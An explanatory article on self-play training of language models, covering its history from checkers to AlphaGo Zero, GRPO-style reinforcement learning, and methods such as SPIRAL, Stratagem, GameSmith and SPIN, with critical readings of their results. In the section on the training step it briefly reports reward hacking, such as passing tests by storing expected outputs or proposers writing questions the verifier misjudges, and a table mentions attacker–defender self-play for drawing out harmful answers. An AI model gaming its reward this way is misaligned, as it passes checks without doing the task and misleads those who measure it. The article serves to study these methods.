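# Self-Play Training of Language Models

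## What self-play is and how it reached language models

Self-play trains a machine-learning system against, or together with, copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In ordinary reinforcement learning someone else supplies the environment, such as a maze or a list of exam questions, but in self-play the learner is part of its own environment, which gets harder as the learner improves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself.

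A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Researchers call it a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. In self-play training, copies of the model take on roles. Two copies may oppose each other in a word game, or one may write problems for another to solve. *Search Self-play* (2025), which applies the method to models that use search tools, describes the general pattern. One model plays the different roles, the rules of the game determine the rewards from what happened, and the rewards are used to update the policy.

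Much current training uses a model's own output but is not self-play. In rejection sampling, developers have a model write many answers, discard the bad ones and train the model on the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, includes such a stage. It is not self-play because the model only answers questions and the filter is not a second player. The reinforcement learning that produced the company's DeepSeek-R1-Zero model is not self-play either, because the questions came from a dataset and no copy of the model posed or contested them. The paper does use the term "self-evolution" for the model's development during this training.

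The term "self-play" is used loosely in borderline cases. *SPADE* (2026) applies it to Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method in which a model grades its own answers. Under a strict definition, that method falls just outside self-play, because a grader is not an opponent, a problem-setter or a partner. *Search Self-play* points to another borderline case, methods that generate new problems but train only the model that solves them. The problem-setter in these methods never adapts to the solver's results.

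### From checkers to Go

Histories of self-play usually start with a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who programmed it. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. His first attempts to let the program learn while playing both sides went badly, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept one formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost too often (usually three times), the program drastically changed Alpha's formula, on the assumption that Alpha was on the wrong track.

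TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did not use the split. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) used a single neural network to estimate the outcome from any position and to choose the moves for both sides. After each move, training moved the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it moved the last estimate towards the actual result. The network began with random weights, and its early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games. Later versions also received hand-made features, and one of them lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

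Self-play became famous in 2017 through a result from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and saw no human games. In each position, a neural network suggested moves, and a tree search explored possible continuations to find a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winners of the finished games, which made the next search stronger. After about three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

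Two details of that work are relevant to language models. First, a new version of the network could generate training games only after winning more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best, a stricter form of Samuel's rule for Beta. Second, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. Better imitation of people did not make it the stronger player. This is harmless in Go because the rules alone determine who won.

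In all these programs the two sides do the same job. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave them different ones. One agent, Alice, sets a task by carrying it out, for example by walking through a maze and switching off a light. The other, Bob, must then undo what Alice did or repeat it from the start. With $t_A$ and $t_B$ for the time that each takes and $\gamma$ for a scaling constant, the rewards are

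$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A).$$

Bob earns more reward by finishing faster. Alice's reward grows with the time Bob needs and shrinks with the time Alice used, so the best task for Alice is the simplest one that Bob cannot yet do. As Bob improves, that task gets harder, so the pair create a series of increasingly difficult lessons without a teacher. In the version where Bob repeats the task, Alice shows that it is possible by completing it first. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call the two "versions of the same agent", although they share only a design and have separate parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

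*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) applies this scheme to text. A proposer writes a question on a given topic, and a solver tries to answer it. The paper traces the idea to robotics work from 2021, but it dates from 2017. Unlike the proposer in the maze version, a language model can write a question that it can't answer, or that has no answer at all.

### Why board games suit the method

Tesauro had already recognized that board games make good testing grounds, because their inputs and measures of success are well defined and a program can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero was given the complete rules of Go and used them both to look ahead and to score finished games. Human scoring of Go is ambiguous when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the developers trained AlphaGo Zero with a scoring rule that a program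 can always apply. Every game could then be scored correctly with very little computation, which let the network learn from millions of games without anyone watching them.

Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and cannot tell which moves were better than others. A copy of the learner is always about as good as the learner, so the learner can win or lose. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how each round improves the system a little, which improves the games it plays against itself, so the next network learns from better games.

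The remaining advantage is that the players' interests are strictly opposed. A zero-sum game is one in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own alone. In a zero-sum game between two players, these definitions together give a guarantee. Write $u(x, y)$ for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$. The second player then receives $-u(x, y)$. If $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by leaving $y^*$, so for every $y$

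$$-u(x^*, y) \le -u(x^*, y^*), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*).$$

A player who follows the equilibrium gets at least the equilibrium value on average, whatever the opponent does. In a symmetric game, where both sides have the same options and payoffs, that value is zero, so the player does not lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each move at random a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock.

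The guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which self-play may not reach. A learner that trains only to beat its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without improving overall. The general framework of Zhang and colleagues therefore draws opponents from a population of policies, and they note that computing an equilibrium is usually intractable in complex games. The problem seems to have been mild in Go, where Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation that earlier work had led them to expect.

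The guarantee does not extend to other kinds of game. With three players, two can gang up on the third. With two players whose interests partly agree, an equilibrium strategy can fail badly against a stranger. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who keeps left in a country that drives on the right will crash. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who both confess serve seven years each, and two who both keep lying serve two. Yet confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. The guarantee does not cover Alice and Bob's game either, because their rewards do not add up to zero. Silver and colleagues called their approach "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", where perfect information means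 that both players see the whole position.

### What open-ended language lacks

Self-play certainly keeps one of its board-game advantages in open-ended language, a well-matched opponent. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a simple way to provide one. Every move in language is a string of text, so a single model can play both sides, with a special prompt telling it when to act as the challenger. The paper uses this method instead of training a separate adversary, which takes extra memory and is notoriously unstable.

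Language mostly lacks the other conditions. Grammar limits what a sentence can look like, but no rulebook lists the legal moves in a discussion of tax policy or defines when the discussion is over. *SPADE* notes that, as a result, rewards are sparse and the "environment" is open-ended language itself. Interests are seldom opposed either, since a person asking for advice and the model giving it share the goal of good advice. The lack of a certain verdict is probably the most serious problem. No one can score an essay as a program scores a Go position, and *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a solver can exploit an imperfect check and so corrupt its own training. An imperfect check also leads to poor choices of new problems when those choices depend on how well the solver seems to be doing. Copies of a model that reward each other may also settle on conventions that only copies share,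 much like the drivers described above.

Researchers have so far worked around this in two main ways. Some restrict language to a game with fixed rules. Others keep to subjects where a program can check the answer, mainly mathematics and code, and use a training method that was not designed for self-play.

### The training step

That method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The older practice was to train a second network, a reward model, on human preferences and use its scores as the reward. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. For mathematics, this function can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run a set of test cases. A verifier is anything that decides whether an answer is correct.

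Most of the self-play work on reasoning turns these verdicts into learning with some form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The step runs as follows. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question. The verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's spread $\sigma_r$ (its standard deviation):

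$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

This number is the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The previous standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, the number DeepSeek used, and 4 are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the spread is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the model more than a routine success on an easy one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the average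 and the model learns nothing from the group, much as a beginner and a grandmaster learn little from playing each other. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore drops such groups. This is also why so much self-play research looks for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

Two brakes keep the step from going too far. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, training maximises the average over questions and answers of

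$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range in a single update. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the probabilities of the current policy $\pi_\theta$ move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

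In practice, the KL penalty often ties the model only weakly to the original. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the reference changed about 25 times. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit the penalty to encourage exploration. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes a growing number of other variants, some of which change the update and others the choice of questions and answers to train on.

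Reinforcement learning works well without self-play. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training on questions with known answers. This kind of training is the baseline for judging self-play on reasoning tasks. Self-play could add a supply of problems or opponents that continues after the human-made ones run out.

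A constant risk in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them in large-scale training. It had no exact rule for scoring general helpfulness, so it used preference-based rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement-learning stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to hacking. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) points out that hand-written rewards can be hacked too. Self-play makes the problem worse in one respect, because a trained proposer can learn to write questions on which the verifier makes mistakes, whereas with a fixed list of questions only the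 answers can exploit the verifier's flaws.

### Four forms

Researchers have applied self-play to language models in four main forms. In SPIRAL, a model plays text games against a copy of itself. SPIN trains a new version of a model to improve on the previous version's answers. In Absolute Zero, one model writes coding problems and solves them. In the fourth form, an attacker tries to draw harmful answers from a defender. Most of this work consists of preprints on models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The forms differ most in who or what judges the outcome, and the judgment is less certain when a trained model makes it.

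| Form | Who plays | What counts as winning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language game | Two copies of one model, on opposite sides | Meeting the game's own winning condition | A program that applies the rules |
| New version against old | The current model and an earlier version of it | Giving better answers than the earlier version, or answers closer to human ones | A set of human-written answers, or a language model acting as judge |
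| Proposer and solver | One copy that writes problems and one that answers them | For the solver, a correct answer; for the proposer, a problem that the solver finds hard | A program run, a proof checker, or agreement among the solver's answers |
| Attacker and defender | One copy that writes harmful or misleading requests and one that responds | For the attacker, an unsafe response; for the defender, a safe one | Usually a trained model that classifies or scores the response |

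## Language games played against a copy

When a game has fixed rules, a program can determine who won, which open-ended text doesn't allow. Cheng and colleagues (2024) were early to use this for language models. Their method, SPAG, trained a model on Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which one player tries to make the other say a secret word. Training was offline, meaning the model first played a batch of games and then trained on the stored records. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three games and trained online, so the model learned from each batch of games as soon as it had played them.

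### One training round

SPIRAL starts each round by choosing a game. In TicTacToe, the players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and three marks in a line win. Kuhn Poker uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players gets one card, and they bet on who holds the higher one. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which each player values differently. Both can profit from a trade, but SPIRAL scores the result only as a win, a draw or a loss, which keeps the reward zero-sum.

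The program that runs the game describes the position in text. The model reads the description and a prompt that assigns it a role, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move in a fixed format. The program extracts the move, updates the position and passes it to the same model in the other role. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Both sides use the same parameters, so any improvement to the model also strengthens its opponent.

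The update uses REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992, and moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{t \in T_p} A_{G,p}(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t^{(p)} \mid s_t, p, G\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of one play of game $G$, $T_p$ is the set of turns that player $p$ took, and $y_t^{(p)}$ is everything the player wrote at turn $t$ in position $s_t$, including the reasoning. The advantage $A_{G,p}$ measures how much better the player did than expected. All of a player's turns in a game receive the same advantage, so in a seven-turn game of TicTacToe, the first player's four turns share one value and the second player's three turns share another. A blunder in a game that the player still won therefore becomes more likely along with the good moves, and training can distinguish them only by averaging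 over many games.

### A running average for each seat

GRPO gets its point of comparison from several answers to the same question. SPIRAL has no such group, and the raw result of a game is a poor substitute when one seat has an advantage. By the end of SPIRAL's training, the first player won 62.4 percent of the self-play games. Role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE) corrects for this with a separate running average of the reward for each game $G$ and each role $p$:

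$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p(\tau), \qquad A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}.$$

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.95, so each new result makes up 5 percent of the average.

Suppose the first player wins 80 percent of the games and loses the rest. Its average reward is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the second player's is −0.6. If the first player wins again, its average rises to 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.62, and its advantage is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The second player's average falls to −0.62, and its advantage is −0.38. If the second player wins instead, the averages move to 0.52 and −0.52. The second player's turns then receive an advantage of 1.52 and the first player's −1.52, so an upset changes the model four times as much as the expected result.

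A single average shared by both roles would have no effect, because the two rewards always sum to zero and so would their average. Every win would still count as 1 and every loss as −1. Training would mostly make whatever the first player wrote more likely and whatever the second player wrote less likely. These effects cancel out over enough games, but they add considerable noise to a step with 128 samples.

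When Liu and colleagues trained without RAE, the noise caused the reasoning before each move to shrink from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until the model wrote only a bare move such as "bet". They call this thinking collapse. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 35 to 12 percent. The size of the updates varied erratically and then dropped to nearly zero, so the model also stopped learning. With RAE, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The paper gives three different times for the collapse: within 100 steps, around step 150 and after 200 steps.

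Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates that drove the model into a degenerate solution, but they do not trace how this happened. The set-up probably made the collapse easier, because the reward depends only on the moves, and in a three-card game a model can choose a tolerable bet with little reasoning. They also set the KL penalty to zero, so the model was not penalised for drifting from its original way of writing.

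### Gains on reasoning tests

The main experiments ran for 400 steps on four models, each with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Training the smallest took about 25 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks without games. Six cover mathematics, from the school-level MATH500 to olympiad problems. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. A fifth model, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already gone through reasoning training. The table gives average scores in percent.

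| Model | Before training | After imitating 25,000 expert games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Only base models, which are trained to continue text but have little or no training in answering questions, made large gains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had that training, gained only 2.0 points. Octothinker's gain of 8.0 points is useful evidence because it is not a Qwen model, and other researchers have raised doubts about gains on Qwen base models.

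For the imitation runs, the much larger Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and the smaller models learned to reproduce 25,000 of its winning game records. Imitation improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 for SPIRAL, and another 27,000 records added nothing. Across three random seeds, SPIRAL averaged 44.5 ± 0.5 and imitation 39.6 ± 0.4, so the difference on this model is unlikely to be due to chance. On Llama, the two methods ended within a point of each other, and imitation was ahead on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

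Most of the gain came from one very small game, Kuhn Poker. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.4 percent when trained on it alone, compared with 41.3 for TicTacToe and 40.0 for Simple Negotiation. Adding TicTacToe to Kuhn Poker lowered the average to 41.3, and only training on all three games reached 44.5. Liu and colleagues describe the games as synergistic, but a lead of 1.1 points over Kuhn Poker alone is weak evidence for that.

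The same model reached 46.0 percent after conventional training on 12,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Training on the games came within 1.5 points of this without using any mathematics problems. The gains from the two kinds of training were partly additive, since a model that played the games after the mathematics training reached 47.9 percent.

### The latest copy or a fixed opponent

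Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against fixed opponents instead of through self-play. The model's average score on the eight benchmarks fell from 34.0 percent before training to 29.6 percent after training against Mistral-Small-3 and to 33.4 percent after training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, while self-play on the same game raised it to 43.4 percent. Performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that chose random moves.

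When trained against Gemini, the model won none of its games against it at step 16, 37.5 percent at step 128 and 62.5 percent at step 384. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses and had stopped learning anything general. In self-play, the model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, so the two were evenly matched, but two equally bad players would also split their games. Games against the stronger Gemini-2.0-Flash give better evidence of progress. The self-play model's average win rate against it rose from 18.2 to 47.1 percent on the three training games. On larger versions that the model had never played, such as TicTacToe on a five-by-five grid, its win rate rose from 11.0 to 36.1 percent, while the imitation model won 18.4 percent.

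Training against fixed opponents may have worked so badly for reasons other than exploitation. A model that loses every game learns very little, and a game against Gemini supplies training text from only one of the two players. The comparison includes no fixed opponent of roughly the learner's strength and no pool of older copies, so it is hard to tell whether the learner needs an opponent that keeps changing or just one it can sometimes beat.

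### From card games to mathematics

The guarantee for equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games covers only the results of the game, so it does not explain why playing would improve a model's mathematics. Liu and colleagues propose that winning requires general habits of reasoning, and that an ever-changing opponent stops the model from memorising replies that work only against one style of play. They name three habits. Case-by-case analysis means going through the possibilities one at a time. Expected value calculation means weighing outcomes by their probability. For example, a player who holds the Jack and faces a bet loses two chips by calling and only one by folding. Pattern recognition means noticing regularities, such as an opponent who has held the King twice in a row.

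To look for these habits, they had the language model GPT-4.1 classify 290 Kuhn Poker records and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems from different stages of training. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the game records and 71 percent of the mathematics solutions, and pattern recognition in 35 and 45 percent, respectively. Expected value calculation appeared in 78 percent of the game records but only 28 percent of the solutions, which is plausible because few mathematics problems involve uncertain payoffs.

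The paper calls these pairs of figures transfer rates, but they show only how common each habit was in each kind of text. Case-by-case analysis is ordinary mathematical practice, and a model might use it more after any training that improves its mathematics. Counting the same habits in the imitation model, or in the one trained on mathematics problems, would have tested this. GPT-4.1 was also instructed to give the clearest examples of transfer and reasons why it works, which partly assumed the conclusion. One of the showcase problems, as summarised in the paper, requires rounding three cosmic ages to the nearest power of 10. The paper marks all the final model's answers correct, although two of them, 20 minutes and 400,000 years, are not rounded that way.

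A related claim is that each game trains its own skill, with TicTacToe teaching spatial reasoning, Kuhn Poker probability and Simple Negotiation strategy. When models trained on a single game played each other, they won at the games expected to suit them. The poker specialist, for instance, won 91.7 percent of its matches against the other two at Pig Dice, a game of pushing one's luck. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, however, all three specialists won between 97.6 and 98.8 percent of their Pig Dice games and finished within three points of each other on the other two unfamiliar games, so the specialisation hardly shows against an outside opponent. Liu and colleagues' evidence that game training improves mathematics test scores is much stronger than their evidence about why.

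### Scoring the reasoning as well as the result

If transferable habits are what matters, training could reward them directly. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, keep SPIRAL's three games and its advantage $A_{\text{game}}$, but have GPT-4 read the game records and adjust it:

$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + \beta\, \psi.$$

The coefficient $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1. It is high for reasoning in general terms, such as listing cases and comparing expected values, and low for rules of thumb about Kings and Queens. The term $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn. Feng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2.

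Because of the multiplication, purely game-specific reasoning ($\varphi = 0$) is not penalised in a lost game with $A_{\text{game}} = -1$, while purely abstract reasoning ($\varphi = 1$) receives the full penalty. The coefficient therefore favours abstract reasoning only where such reasoning wins more often than average. The added term, by contrast, can reward both players at once, so the training signal is no longer zero-sum. It also reintroduces a model judge, although the main attraction of these games was that a program could determine the result.

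Feng and colleagues report clear gains for Stratagem over SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base, for example from 71.0 to 76.0 percent on MATH500 and from 45 to 60 percent on AMC 2023. These gains are relative to their own rerun of SPIRAL, which did much worse than the original. Over the eight benchmarks that both papers use, the rerun averages 37.5 percent and Stratagem 43.3 percent, while Liu and colleagues reported 44.5 percent for SPIRAL. Some of the tests are also small. The gain on AIME 2024, from 10 to 20 percent, amounts to three more problems out of 30.

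Removing $\psi$ lowered the scores on eight of nine benchmarks, but Feng and colleagues did not try removing $\varphi$. Five annotators, who did not know which model had written each sample, rated 50 samples of reasoning from each model. On a scale from 1 to 5, Stratagem scored 4.06 for abstraction and SPIRAL 3.24. Because the annotators judged much the same qualities that GPT-4 had rewarded, their ratings confirm that the training produced the intended kind of reasoning, but do not show how much it helps with mathematics.

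### A larger supply of games

SPIRAL replaces hand-made problems with hand-made games, and Liu and colleagues list its dependence on these games among its limitations. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have language models write the games instead. One model invents the rules and programs them inside one of three templates, taken from SPIRAL's three games. Fixed code in the template hands out the rewards and controls what each player sees, so a badly written game cannot reward both players or reveal a hidden card. A second model programs the same rules without seeing the first version, and the system rejects the game if the two programs ever produce different outcomes. This produced 26 new games. Varying the notation, rules and size of these games and the original three gave 336 variants.

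With so many variants, RAE runs into trouble. It keeps a separate average for every variant and seat, and training visits most of them only a few times. Li and colleagues replace it with an estimator called CRAB, whose baseline combines two sources:

$$b = \frac{K'\,\bar{y} + \kappa\, m}{K' + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the $K'$ other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The number $m$ is a prediction from a simple linear model fitted to earlier results from all the variants, and $\kappa$ sets the weight on $m$. The model plays each sampled game five times, so $K'$ is 4. With $\kappa = 4$, the average and the prediction have equal weight. If the four other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the position was before each move, so a win from a poor position earns more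 credit.

The model first learns to imitate games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, then trains by playing against a copy of itself. The table gives average scores in percent on 13 benchmarks, a different set from SPIRAL's.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | Then self-play with RAE | Then self-play with CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
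| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. On Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17.0 points and self-play with CRAB added another 2.4. Each of the 12 self-play runs took roughly 760 GPU hours (about 9,100 in total), compared with about 23 for each of the 16 imitation runs. RAE improved the two Qwen models, but with the larger set of games its scores typically peaked within the first 40 steps and then fell well below the starting point.

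These results suggest that SPIRAL's imitation baseline, which did clearly worse than self-play, was weaker than it could have been. In Li and colleagues' experiments, imitation on the three original games alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5 to 60.6 percent, and self-play with RAE then added only 1.9 points. However, the two papers use different benchmarks and imitation recipes, and Li and colleagues did not start self-play directly from the base model, so their work does not establish how far self-play could have gone on its own.

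Much of the benefit of imitation comes from having a strong teacher, whatever the subject. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8 percent by imitating the same amount of text from Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, and Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher when trained on such solutions than when trained on the games. A greater variety of games also helped. With the number of records held constant, training on 4 families of games gave 59.1 percent and training on 23 gave 63.5.

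### Learning from a separate game-playing system

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, train a separate network for each of four board games, including Connect4 and a simplified Othello, using the combination of self-play and tree search that AlphaGo Zero popularized. For each recorded position, the search supplies a preferred move, an alternative and, where available, a likely reply. A program checks these moves by replaying them and turns them into a written explanation. The language model learns from these explanations and never plays against itself, so under a strict definition this is not self-play training of a language model. This method is attractive because the quality of the explanations does not depend on how well the language model plays.

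In the most successful version, the language model first writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the expert's explanation, then assigns a probability to each possible next word at each point in that answer, and training moves the original model's probabilities towards the copy's. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6 percent and its win rate on unfamiliar games from 15 to 45 percent.

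As a control, Molfetta and colleagues ran the same procedure with explanations from a simple player that followed fixed rules and did no search, and the mathematics score still rose to 33.9 percent. Expert search therefore accounts for only 2.7 points of the 12.5-point gain. The effect also varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B gained 3.1 points with its reasoning mode off and 0.1 with it on, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3.

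### Four different starting points

All four papers test Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, and they disagree widely about how good it was before training.

| Work | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | 65.8 | 76.0 |
| Li and colleagues (imitation stage only) | 63.2 | 79.4 |
| Molfetta and colleagues | 56.4 | 74.0 |

The scores span 17 points before training and about 5 after. The model and the 500 problems are the same, so the differences before training must come from how each team prompted and graded the model. A base model often loses marks by rambling or by leaving its answer where the grader cannot find it, and training on games can fix that without improving its mathematics. Feng and colleagues gave the model the same instruction in the games and the mathematics tests, to reason step by step and put the final answer in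 a box. SPIRAL's early games also suggest trouble with the rules or the format. They lasted 1.69 moves on average, and a win at TicTacToe takes at least five, so the untrained model was probably losing most games through invalid moves.

Li and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same game records with the reasoning deleted and only the boxed moves left. Its average fell from 45.5 to 28.8 percent, so the written reasoning was essential to the gain, and practice with the answer format cannot fully explain it.

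## Learning to beat one's own earlier answers

For ordinary requests, no program can decide which answer wins, so self-play needs another way to choose. SPIN treats an answer from an existing dataset as better than anything the model writes. Self-rewarding training has the model score its own answers, and methods based on the Nash equilibrium use a model of people's preferences.

### Telling its own answers from the dataset's

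*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning. SPIN starts with a model already trained to reproduce answers from a dataset of examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the current version answers prompts from that dataset, and a new version learns to tell each of these answers from the dataset's answer to the same prompt. The new version then becomes the opponent and writes the answers for the next round.

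SPIN has no separate network for telling the answers apart. It scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much more probable the new version makes it than the old version did:

$$f(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}.$$

A high score amounts to a guess that the answer came from the dataset. With $y$ for the dataset's answer and $y'$ for the old version's, training minimises the average of

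$$\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z}).$$

At the start of a round the two versions are identical, so both scores are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the dataset's answer 100 times more probable and the model's own answer 100 times less probable, the scores differ by 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.34 with $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used in all but the last round. Because the score is computed from the model's own probabilities, the model learns to recognise its old answers by becoming less likely to write them.

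The formula is almost identical to that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. SPIN doesn't need anyone to mark the pairs because it always treats the dataset's answer as the better one.

Chen and colleagues also work out where a round would end if training minimised the loss exactly:

$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

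Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the first makes up 60 percent of the dataset's answers but only 50 percent of the model's. With $\lambda = 1$, the next version of the model gives the first answer 60 percent of the time, matching the dataset in one step. With $\lambda = 5$, it does so only 52 percent of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, 98 percent, far more often than in the dataset. Real training makes only two passes over the data in each round and may stop far from the exact minimum, but the example shows why a small $\lambda$ is risky when the model is already close to the dataset. Chen and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 5 for the last round.

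The loop reaches a stopping point once the old version gives every answer with the same probability as the dataset, because no change to the model can then lower the loss. Chen and colleagues prove this, and also that at any other point some value of $\lambda$ allows further improvement, provided the model can match the dataset.

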